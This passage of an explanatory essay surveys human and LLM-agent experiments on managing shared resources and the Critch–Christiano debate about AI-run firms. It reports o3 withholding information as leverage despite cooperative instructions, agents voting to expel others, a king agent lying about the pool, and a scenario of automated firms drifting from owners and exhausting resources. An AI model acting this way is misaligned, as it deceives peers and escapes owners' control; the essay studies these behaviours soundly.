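- Most of the people who must follow the rules can take part in changing them.
- The people who watch for violations are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated violations.
- Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
- The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
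- Where the resource is part of a larger system, small groups manage local matters within larger ones.

The principles work together because most people will keep to a limit only if they believe others are keeping to it too. Monitoring gives them that assurance. If a fisher breaks the rule in a bad month, a small first fine shows him that others noticed, without turning him against the group.

Bodrum, another Turkish fishery, had few if any of these features. Large trawlers arrived and competed with the small boats already there, and tourist charter boats added to the crowding. The law required trawlers to stay three miles from shore, but the authorities did not enforce it. The local cooperative could not settle the conflict, and competition among the fishers wiped out most of what they could have earned.

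Ostrom studied only resources that each lay within one country and had between 50 and 15,000 people depending heavily on them. Comparing successes with failures also cannot establish that the rules caused the successes, because people in a peaceful village may find it easier both to keep rules and to look after their pasture.

### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

Experiments can separate these possibilities because the experimenter decides which groups may talk or punish. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) challenged the assumption that people can make credible promises only if an outside authority enforces them.

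In the main version, which had the same structure as the example of eight families sharing a pasture, eight people each received 25 tokens a round. A token invested privately earned 5 cents in the experiment's currency. If the group put X tokens into the common pool, each earned 23 − X/4 cents, so every extra token lowered the return on all the others. The group did best with 36 tokens in the pool. Each token then earned 14 cents, 9 more than it would have earned privately, for a total gain of 324 cents. At the Nash equilibrium, each person puts in 8 tokens, or 64 in all. Each token then earns 7 cents, and the total gain falls to 128 cents, about 39% of the maximum.

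Some groups could talk, either once or before every round. In others, a player could pay a fee to fine someone else.

| | Share of the attainable gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no punishment | 21% | 21% |
| Punishment without talk | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| One discussion, group rejects punishment | 56% | 56% |
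| One discussion, group adopts punishment | 93% | 90% |

Players who could not talk to each other did even worse than the equilibrium for purely self-interested players. A single discussion more than doubled the gain, although talk should make no difference to such players when nobody can enforce a promise. Punishment alone did more harm than good once its cost to the players was counted. Groups that discussed the problem and then chose to have penalties did best, but only a handful of groups had that choice, and the ones that chose penalties may have been more cooperative to begin with.

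### LLM agents around a lake

The LLM agents that drained the energy reserve could not talk to one another, so they could not agree on a limit. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) let agents talk in a simulation called GovSim, which became the starting point for most later work.

Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, find out what everyone took, and then talk freely. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. The agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely, but taking slightly more every month depletes the stock. If each takes 12, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and the third month's catch empties the lake.

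Piatti and colleagues also presented the same problem as a shared pasture and a polluted river, and ran each model five times in each setting. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and most models never did. AI companies have since replaced all of these models, so the survival rates describe the systems of 2024 and are weak evidence about current ones.

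When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions between agents from their game, four of the better models overused the resource by 22% more. The agents had mostly used the discussions to negotiate and share information. Only about 1% of what they wrote was about excuses or punishment, and the game gave them no way to fine or expel anyone. That weakness became clear when a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four agents who had already had three months to settle on a limit. GPT-4o's survival rate dropped to 33.3%, although in one run the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

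Some of the failures evidently came from agents not working out how much they could safely take, rather than from greed. When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the most each could take without shrinking the stock if everyone took the same amount, groups lasted four months longer on average.

### Norms and laws that agents write

GovSim's agents knew how the lake worked, but the agents in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) had no formula for their payoffs and had to learn from experience how hard to fish. They saw how some of the others were doing and could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. Each round, they proposed and voted on a norm for the group in plain language. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

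Gupta and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out what helped. Groups that could neither learn from their peers' results nor vote on a norm lasted 16.2 rounds on average. With learning from peers alone they lasted 17.6, and with voting alone 27.1. Groups that started with selfish views, such as catching as much as possible while fish were plentiful, lasted 38.2 rounds with voting alone, longer than when they could also learn from peers. This is probably because the agent with the best recent results may be the one that overfished most, and the others copy it. Voting alone did not help every model. GPT-4o lasted only 16.7 rounds with it, compared with 32.3 for the other models.

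Agents are not bound by a norm of this kind, but in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let them pass laws that took effect automatically. Five agents shared a lake like GovSim's, and each needed 7 fish a round. An agent that fell short and had no savings dropped out permanently. Agents wrote laws as short computer programs. Software tested each law and showed voters what it would do, and a majority could enact it. A law could limit catches, move fish between agents or remove an agent from the group. Rehm ran each condition five times with each of eight models, for a total of 40 runs per condition.

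When the lake could supply 50 fish a round and the agents needed 35, letting the agents make their own rules seemed to help. The group finished without anyone starving in 30 of 40 runs, compared with 21 when agents could talk but not make rules. After correction for the number of comparisons in the study, this difference could be due to chance.

In the harshest version, the lake gradually shrank until it could supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents. Self-government succeeded in one of 40 runs of this version, and no run succeeded without it. Across all three levels of scarcity, 17% of proposed laws would have removed a named member, but only 1.6% of these passed.

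Rehm attributes much of the failure to these votes, but voters had good reason to reject many of the proposals. In a full lake, removing one agent would have been enough, yet 91 of the 118 proposals that named victims in the harshest version would have removed at least two. When Rehm let one agent enact laws without a vote, every removal went through, but only six of 40 runs succeeded.

A common fund of 100 fish worked better. The lake's eventual shortfall was 7 fish a round, or 84 over 12 rounds, so a well-run fund could cover it. Agents had to pass a law before using the fund. Eleven of 40 groups finished without starvation, ten of them with all five members. Letting the models reason for longer also produced 11 successes, but all of those groups had removed somebody. The two results score equally on Rehm's measure because it counts only starvation as a loss. A welfare function that counted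 the expelled agents would rank the fund well ahead.

The wording of the ballot also strongly affected the vote. Rehm showed voters the same removal law in different forms. 8% voted for it when the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, compared with 55% when the removal would come in a later round, so that the preview named nobody. Two-thirds of voters in the second case mentioned removal in their reasons, so most understood what the law did. Whoever designs the ballot therefore has considerable power over a group that appears to govern itself.

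### Bosses and kings

Ostrom also studied users with unequal power. With James Cox and James Walker, she ran an experiment on 280 people in groups of four. In some groups, one person moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. This person was either a "boss", who faced the same limit as everyone else, or a "king", who could take everything that was left. Unequal power pushed the groups towards the outcome Hardin predicted.

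*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts the game for LLM agents and extends it to 12 rounds. The agents draw on a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles, up to $120. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. The agents cannot talk to or punish one another. Across 11 models, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than in groups of equals, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

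The kings often hurt themselves. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes it all earns $25, and the game ends. A king who also takes $15 earns $5 from that and $15 from the $60 left in the pool, and the pool refills. If this repeats for 12 rounds, the king earns $240. Self-interest alone does not explain why the pool collapsed in the first round with GPT-4o mini as king.

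Borah's experiment measures the damage unequal power does when there are no rules against abusing it. It does not test whether the others could have restrained a king by threatening to punish him. The result still matters for markets, because the owner of a trading platform often sees other firms' orders before acting, much as a boss or king does.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Users can adopt some institutions instead of inventing them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several standard institutions, using six models and four games in which each player gains by not cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other gets nothing.

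A *contract* changes these payoffs. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give that cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the 2 points from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector earns 2 points, more than the 1 point from defecting in return. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

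A *mediator* plays on behalf of anyone who asks it to. For example, it could cooperate if both players delegate to it and defect if only one does. If your partner has delegated, you earn 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing.

*Repetition* works because players who betray a partner risk losing future cooperation. In CoopEval, there was always an 80% chance of another round. If both players stop cooperating for good after any betrayal, steady cooperation earns 10 points on average and immediate betrayal earns 7. With *reputation*, players change partners every round but can see their new partner's recent record.

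Tewolde and colleagues proved that all of these arrangements can support cooperation among rational players. For reputation, their proof of the strongest result requires that players can also see the records of a partner's past partners. The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested a wider range of arrangements in a more realistic setting. Eighteen agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3, each made one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. An agent could accept a trade and keep the other side's goods without delivering its own. All the agents could send messages, and their instructions said they had no obligation to cooperate. After every 50 rounds, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the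 34 traders.

The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation in CoopEval, and the average honest agent's total points over 200 rounds in the marketplace.

| | CoopEval | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| No added arrangement | 7% | 1,209 |
| Reputation | 23–32% | 1,105 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 1,556 |
| Contracts | 80% | 1,130 |
| Freedom to drop and add trading partners | – | 1,352 |
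| Outside regulator with fines and suspensions | – | 1,288 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | – | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | – | 685 |

Contracts did best in CoopEval but worse than talk alone in the marketplace. One contract covered the whole game in CoopEval, while marketplace agents had to propose and sign contracts for individual deliveries, and many refused to avoid risking the penalty for failing to deliver. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. Using the mediator took one step and cost nothing. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so small differences between the scores mean little, but the drop in trade is too large to dismiss.

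The market where agents could pay to punish others did worst. It seems likely that they wasted points on punishing one another or traded less for fear of it. Ng and Shen think each agent left the punishing to others, but then the market should have done about as well as with talk alone, and honest agents earned 41% less than that even in the first 50 rounds, before any of the built-in cheats arrived. Groups of people in the laboratory also lost most of their gains when they could punish but not talk. The market with only talk held up surprisingly well, with honest agents earning 318 points in the first 50 rounds and 283 in the last 50, when nearly half the traders were cheats.

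Cooperation among AI models can survive competition under the right arrangement. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned most. Without any arrangement, the players' share of the possible gain fell from 7% to 2%. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, it rose to at least 99%, because cooperative models then earned more than uncooperative ones.

### When the users are strangers

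Törbel's villagers knew one another and expected to share the pasture for life, whereas agents in a market may be numerous and anonymous, and their owners can replace them in seconds. CoopEval gives some idea of how much this matters, because its agents gained at most about half as much when their partners changed every round. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, which is the opposite of what a reputation system requires.

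The boundary around the group is the hardest of Ostrom's principles to keep. Ostrom notes in *Reformulating the Commons* that most common-pool resources are so large that keeping people out is costly. Keeping out software agents is even harder, because the owner of a banned agent can send in a copy under a new name. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that cheats a trusting partner and then changes its name earns 3 points every round, compared with 2 for honest play. A deposit of more than 1 point for each new name, returned if the agent plays honestly and lost if it cheats, would remove that advantage. But someone has to hold the deposits and decide who has cheated.

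Fines, bans and votes all depend on knowing who is behind each agent. A penalty that rises with each offence has no effect if an agent can return under a new identity, because every offence then counts as its first. If each agent has one vote, an owner with a thousand copies can outvote everyone else. Rehm's agents had one vote each only because Rehm fixed the group's membership. In an open market, a platform or regulator would have to tie each agent to a person or company and give votes to the owners.

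Other principles carry over more easily. Monitoring may become easier, because a platform can record every trade and an electricity meter can record every kilowatt-hour, whereas a fisher has to be on the water to see who has taken his place. Rules can still suit local conditions, and software can settle simple disputes quickly. However, the mediators in both experiments were programs that always did what they had promised. A company that ran a real mediator would see both sides' offers and could profit from them, so traders would need some way to inspect or replace it.

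How much outside help a group needs therefore depends on the system. A factory and its regular suppliers are few, know one another and expect to keep trading, so they are closest to Ostrom's villages. An energy community like the one in the simulation could tie each agent to a household and its meter, giving the group a boundary and a way to monitor use. An online marketplace open to anyone's agents has no boundary or monitoring until the platform creates them.

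Users' right to make their own rules also needs a limit in a market, because sellers could use it to collude. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the arrangements they tested could support collusion. A competition authority could not approve whatever rules a group of selling agents adopted, because the customers who would pay for those rules had no vote.

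## Would more capable agents avoid the failure?

Fines, deposits and bans would matter less if agents could foresee a collapse and agree to prevent it. Some researchers therefore expect the problem to shrink as AI systems get better at planning. Others expect more capable agents to pursue their local payoffs more effectively and reach the collapse sooner.

### Critch and Christiano

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes a pessimistic scenario. Technology companies sell software that recommends profitable decisions, and it soon does most of managers' work. Firms that keep people in charge fall behind, so nearly all firms automate. The automated firms trade mainly with one another, too fast for governments to follow, and each in effect maximises production in its own industry. They sell people so many cheap goods that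 nobody can prove harm in court. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch retold the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks automating to keep up, and it ended the same way each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. If competition drives the process, shutting down one firm's system achieves little because another firm takes its place. Critch wanted developers to give AI systems strong preferences against harming people, but he also wanted someone to reduce the competitive pressure.

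Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that the story works only if the systems are badly misaligned, meaning they do not try to do what their owners want. An AI chief executive that wanted to benefit its shareholders could automate and trade as efficiently as any rival, and spend the proceeds on what the shareholders cared about. If water ran short, it would work to secure water for them. If it saw the economy heading for disaster, it would tell the board, and the firms or their AI systems could try to negotiate a way out. Carl Shulman agreed, and added that a few governments have enough power to stop such a race, and that their leaders would want to if they expected to die in it.

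Critch answered that boards would tell the AI chief executive to stop consulting them, because consultation slows a company down. Every board would wish that the others were more careful, but none could go first without falling behind, and competition law might stop them from agreeing to take more care together. The company would then drift a little further from its owners' wishes with each decision, and the losses would compound. If each of 10,000 decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owners valued, only about 37% would be left. Christiano considered a system that keeps its board content while drifting like this a textbook case of misalignment, so he and Critch disagreed partly about what "misalignment" means.

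Critch has to assume that competition punishes any firm that pauses to consult its owners, and that owners and governments cannot agree on limits, or enforce them, even after they see the danger. He also has to assume that prices fail to limit the use of scarce resources. If farmland ran short while people still owned land and shares, its price would rise and firms would use less of it. Oxygen fits his story better because nobody owns the air, so firms would not have to pay more for it as it ran short.

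Christiano has to assume that AI systems can forecast the danger and will report it honestly, and that their owners can then act together in time. A forecast alone is not enough, since the families on the overgrazed pasture could calculate their loss exactly and still have no reason to remove an animal. He also has to assume that the owners' interests include everyone else's, because a system that served its shareholders perfectly could still poison a river used only by people who own no shares.

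Experiments with LLM agents can test whether more capable agents foresee a collapse and whether foresight changes what they do. The dispute about whole economies depends on both questions, but the experiments are far too small to settle it.

### The energy reserve at four levels of scarcity

The energy reserve is a favourable test for Christiano's side, because saving energy would have protected each household's own future supply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested three models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, using four copies of the same model in each run. In the main versions, the households needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve. These versions differed only in the reserve's growth rate, which limited how much it could refill in one round to 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh. Each model played each version ten times, for 24 rounds a run, without knowing when the run would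 end.

The main score is the *reserve gap*, the average shortfall below the level at which the reserve refills fastest, as a fraction of that level. When the reserve is in full working order, that level is 30 kWh, so a night that ends with 15 kWh counts as 0.5, an empty reserve as 1, and 30 kWh or more as 0. The table gives the average gap for each model, followed by calculated benchmarks for the social planner and for an approximate equilibrium among households that care only about their own service.

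| Most the reserve can refill in a round | 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Social planner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested households, patient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested households, impatient | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

The models preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as the households needed, so the instructions alone did not make them drain it. For each model, the gap was larger in every run at 10 kWh than in any run at 11 kWh. The gaps were larger still when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues combined a fast-growing reserve with demand raised to 16.2 kWh, so slow refilling was not the cause.

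At the highest level of scarcity, 29 of 30 runs emptied the reserve. In those runs, it first ran dry on average in round 20 with GPT, round 17 with Gemini and round 14 with Grok. Households that never held back would have emptied it in round 10, so the models did adjust, but not by enough. They took between 17 and 40 kWh per run from the utility grid, more than nine-tenths of it in the second half of the run. That is 6% to 15% of the 264 kWh they would have needed from the reserve over a whole run if they had switched nothing off. The shortage was moderate by round 24, but it would have continued as long as the reserve stayed empty.

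### Self-interest plus impatience

The patient households in the table weight each round at 95% of the one before, so they value service ten rounds away about 60% as much as service now. The impatient households weight each round at 90% of the one before, so they value it about 35% as much. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that self-interest alone cannot explain the depletion, because the patient households preserve the reserve.

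In these calculations, the reserve runs down only when households are both impatient and indifferent to one another. Even at the highest scarcity, a planner who discounts the future as steeply as the impatient households preserves the reserve, because she counts the loss to all households from each kilowatt-hour drawn.

The models' results look much like those of the impatient households, and Grok's match them almost exactly. But the models never saw a discount rate, and several ways of thinking would produce the same outcome. An agent might plan only a few rounds ahead or misunderstand how the reserve refills. It might expect the others to drain the reserve whatever it does, which would make saving energy pointless. It might also expect the run to end soon, since these agents did not know how long it would be. An agent that thinks each round has a 10% chance of being the last should act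 just like an impatient household.

The benchmarks are approximate too. The calculations fix the fractions that each household contributes, switches off and requests, whereas the models could change them every round. The search for an equilibrium could also have missed a better strategy.

### More time to think

Many current models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before they answer. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the highest-scarcity version with high effort. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, far more than chance would explain. GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but both changes could easily be chance. Even with Gemini, the average reserve dropped below its best level at some point.

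Neither poor planning nor a conflict of interest seems to explain the whole failure, because not all three models improved, and Gemini improved a lot without any new rule or incentive. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not explain why the models differed.

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are light models built to be cheap. All the agents worked from the same instructions, and the reserve was artificial. The agents also could not communicate, which is the most important limit for the dispute between Critch and Christiano, because Christiano's reply depends on AI systems warning people and negotiating.

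### When helping is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents could communicate freely but did not always cooperate. Ten copies of a model had tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who had what. Agents could request, send and submit as much as they liked, and they kept a copy of anything they sent. Every agent had instructions to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

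The best strategy is for an agent to ask for everything it needs, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A program that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Yadav and colleagues compared eight models with this program, running each model five times.

| | Share of the program's output | When software answers all requests | When software makes all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
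| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 76% | 71% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 95% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 26% | 86% |
| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 14% | 30% |

OpenAI's o3 is more capable than o3-mini but completed only a third as many tasks. Across the eight models, output had a correlation of only 0.16 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. This is weak evidence that capability makes no difference, because with eight models a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to stand out from chance, and people's votes are a poor measure of planning. The o3 result is more informative because the last two columns separate skill from willingness to help.

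o3 reached 95% when software answered every request, which shows that it could ask for what it needed and finish its tasks. It reached 15% when software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. Its private notes may explain why. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", and 39% of the notes mentioned withholding or leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. o3 had nothing to bargain for, since it lost nothing by sharing and every agent had the same instructions. A payment of $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of what a task earned, nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half of the program's.

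Yadav and colleagues also blame withholding for o3-mini's losses, but this explanation is less convincing. In the ordinary version, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and reached 50% of the program's output. It dropped to 17% when software took over half of its work. An agent that is willing to help should not do worse when it has less to do, so the large number of automatic requests may have changed how o3-mini behaved.

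### Reasoning models and public goods

Other experiments put the agents' payoffs in conflict. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone. Seven agents each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds. Each round, they chose between a group that could reward and punish its members and one that could not. A group's contributions grew by 60% and were shared equally among its members. If all seven agents were in one group, a contributed token was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

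The study compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step. The ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none ever contributed 5 or fewer. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and 69% of its contributions were 5 or fewer. In one round it explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, which is correct for a single round without punishment.

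Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning often undermines cooperation, but the prompt gave the agents no goal. A model that knows textbook economics games might reasonably assume that it should maximise its own tokens. If so, it understood the game but guessed a selfish aim. Non-reasoning models also did not always earn more. GPT-4o-mini contributed 14.9 tokens on average but earned less per round than o1-preview, a reasoning model that contributed 9.2.

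The results for o3-mini at three levels of effort are stranger.

| Reasoning effort | Average contribution | Punishments per reward | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 |

With more effort, the agents contributed more but earned less. Punishment probably explains this, because it costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, whereas a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. At high effort, the agents earned less than the 40 tokens they would each have made if nobody had contributed or punished. That row comes from a single run, so the pattern needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

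### Larger groups

Critch's story has many firms, whereas Shulman's reply depends on a few powerful governments. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied how much the number of agents matters. Asking a model for every move in a large group is expensive, so they had each model write complete strategies as code in advance. Some prompts asked for strategies that put the group first and others for selfish ones. The strategies then played one another in groups of up to 256, without communicating.

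Willis and colleagues also simulated how people might choose their AI assistants. Each simulated user started with one of three light models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and either a collective or a selfish prompt. Users then tended to copy others who earned more. The table gives the long-run result on a scale from 0% (the worst possible outcome for the group) to 100% (the best).

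| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
| Disaster that half the group must pay to avert | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

In their public goods game, a contribution doubles before everyone shares it. A contributor gets back half of what it gives in a group of four, but only 3% in a group of 64. Some small groups also consist entirely of cooperators by chance. Those groups do well, so other users copy them. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of cooperators, and at that size most users ended up with selfish prompts.

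A group of 64 Gemini agents, all given collective prompts, still achieved only about half of what the shared resource could yield, while Claude and GPT agents did well at that size. So a large group may need some way to settle how much each agent can take, even when all of them are prompted to cooperate.

An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, claimed that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes when users wanted to put themselves first. The revised version tests different models and no longer makes this claim. In the earlier results, when most prompts asked for exploitative strategies, two older models, Llama 3.1 70b and Mistral 7b, preserved the shared resource better than the newer Claude, Gemini and GPT models. But the older models' strategies hardly changed between the collective and exploitative prompts, so they may have protected the resource mainly because they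 were bad at following selfish instructions, in which case a more capable model would lose this advantage.

### Knowing the right answer

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) found that an agent can also understand the stakes and not act on them. In its game, six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p.

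If every player pays an equal share of 20, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each can expect 40(1 − p). The two are equal at p = ½, so the group does best to pay nothing when the risk is lower and exactly 120 when it is higher. At p = 0.1, players who pay their full share give up 16 of the 36 units they could have expected.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models that companies might deploy in large numbers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of them paid roughly the equal share at every risk level above zero. Four of the five paid something even when there was no risk of catastrophe. Removing hints about equal shares and loaded words such as "disaster" from the prompt did not change the pattern.

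When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy paid more and changed their answer as the risk changed. They still contributed the same amount, so confusion alone does not explain their behaviour. Telling the agents that only their own payoff mattered reduced most models' contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then switched from contributing little at low risk to contributing its full share at high risk.

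A fixed habit of paying the equal share works well at high risk if everyone has it, but a single missed payment makes the group miss its target. Suppose p is 0.9 and one player skips the last payment, so the pool ends at 118. All six players would have kept 20 units if the pool had reached 120. Now the player who skipped can expect only 2.2 units, which is still more than the 2 units each of the others can expect.

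For this reason, when agents copy more successful ones, the result depends on which agents they compare themselves with. In simulations by Huynh and colleagues, copying favoured the model that contributed least when the whole population was a single group of six. When 30 agents were mixed at random into groups of six, copying favoured the model that contributed exactly its share at moderate and high risk, because agents could also copy players from groups that had reached the target. This is consistent with the findings of Willis and colleagues, who made the groups themselves larger and so reduced each agent's influence on its own group.

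### Does capability help only when goals are shared?

These results might fit together if capability helps agents that share a goal but find it hard to plan, and helps less when their payoffs conflict. The Beer Game supports this for shared goals, since newer GPT and Llama models ran the chain at much lower cost than older ones, although a small Qwen model beat them all. For conflicting payoffs, the supporting evidence is that o1-mini contributed little in the public goods game.

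Several other results do not fit. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, all the agents had a common goal and an easy plan, yet o3 did worse than o3-mini. The effect of the small payment suggests that o3 may not have really adopted the common goal, but it also means that a prompt cannot guarantee that agents share a goal. In GovSim, the stronger models preserved the fish better even though their interests conflicted. In the energy reserve, more effort helped Gemini a great deal, but GPT and Grok had the same planning problem and did not improve.

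A better test is to ask what would happen if every agent pursued its own long-term payoff without making mistakes. Patient households would preserve the energy reserve, so an agent that corrects its errors there should do more good than harm. But on Hardin's pasture, flawless self-interest causes the overgrazing. In a single round of the public goods game, it leads everyone to contribute nothing, so an agent that cooperates out of habit or misunderstands a selfish instruction helps the group, and greater capability would remove that kind of mistake too.

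This explains the results for Gemini, o1-mini and the older models that ignored exploitative prompts. It does not explain those for GPT and Grok, which had reason to save energy but did not learn to do so by thinking longer, or for o3, which gained nothing by withholding. Perhaps more reasoning makes a model better at carrying out whatever approach it starts with, including a bad one such as treating colleagues as rivals, but this is a guess that none of these studies tested directly.

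In Critch's story about AI-run firms, each firm acts sensibly given what the others do, so making the firms smarter would not help unless they could change the rules of their competition. Christiano expects smarter firms to do that by informing their owners and negotiating. The agents in most of the experiments above did not have that option, because they could not talk or make binding promises. Contracts greatly increased cooperation in CoopEval, but the experimenters' software enforced them automatically, and Critch doubts that competing firms and countries could agree on anything comparable.

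None of the studies in this section tested the strongest models on the market in October 2026. The collective-risk study used inexpensive production models, and o3 dates from 2025. A useful next experiment would test the strongest models on two versions of the energy-reserve task, the original and one in which households can sign enforceable limits. If the models preserved the reserve in the original version, without communicating, the earlier failures were probably planning errors that better models can correct. If they preserved it only when they could sign limits, even the strongest models would still need enforcement.

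## Does more information help or harm?

The households in the energy reserve could not tell one another how much they planned to draw, and most players in the Beer Game never saw what customers were buying. Showing agents more of the system they share usually makes orders steadier in supply chains, though by less than one might hope, but in markets and power grids it can lead many agents to do the same thing at the same time.

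### Sharing stock data in the Beer Game

Croson and Donohue ran two versions of the Beer Game on the same day in 2002, with 44 students in each. Customers bought between 0 and 8 cases a week at random, and all the players knew this. In the first, players saw only their own stock. In the second, a bar chart on every screen also showed the stock or backlog of all four team members.

Over 48 weeks, the average variance of a player's orders was a third lower with the chart (21.7) than without it (32.6). The distributors and factories, at the top of the chain, gained the most. Croson and Donohue suggest that the chart helped them prepare for swings in orders from below. An order took two weeks to reach the next player, so a distributor who watched the chart could see a retailer running short well before the resulting orders arrived.

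Even with the chart, orders became more variable at 69% of the links between players, compared with 82% without it. Players also continued to neglect beer they had ordered but not yet received. With the chart, an extra case in stock reduced the average player's order by 0.19 cases, while an extra case on its way reduced it by only 0.03. Under the best policy, either would have reduced the order by one case. Of the 44 players with the chart, 42 gave less weight to beer on its way than to beer in stock, compared with all 44 without it.

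The evidence for even this partial benefit is not very strong. By the usual two-sided test, chance alone would produce a difference in variance this large about 6% of the time. Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”*, describe a repeat of the experiment with 484 students at two American universities. Sharing data lowered the median variance by 36% at Wisconsin–Madison, which was just statistically significant, and by 14% at Texas–Dallas, which was not. They call this a partial replication.

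At both universities, a few players also placed enormous orders. At Madison, these orders raised the average variance from 1,148 without shared data to 4,647 with it, even though the median variance fell. The increase could be due to chance, but some teams still did very badly while the typical player ordered more steadily.

In *Response to Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, Croson and Donohue (2022) point out that some of the Dallas students played from home. People in the same room can see that everyone else has received the same information, which may make them more willing to rely on it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment was not designed to test it.

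### Sharing stock data among LLM agents

Two research groups repeated the comparison with LLM agents and got different results. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran 32 games of 20 weeks with each of four models. Shared stock data lowered the variance of orders for every model and cut the chain's total costs by 9% to 27%. The table compares the median variance for their agents with the figures for students.

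| | Without shared data | With shared data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, original experiment | 17.3 | 13.2 | −24% |
| Students, Dallas | 20.5 | 17.6 | −14% |
| Students, Madison | 30.9 | 19.8 | −36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 | −41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 | −23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 | −10% |
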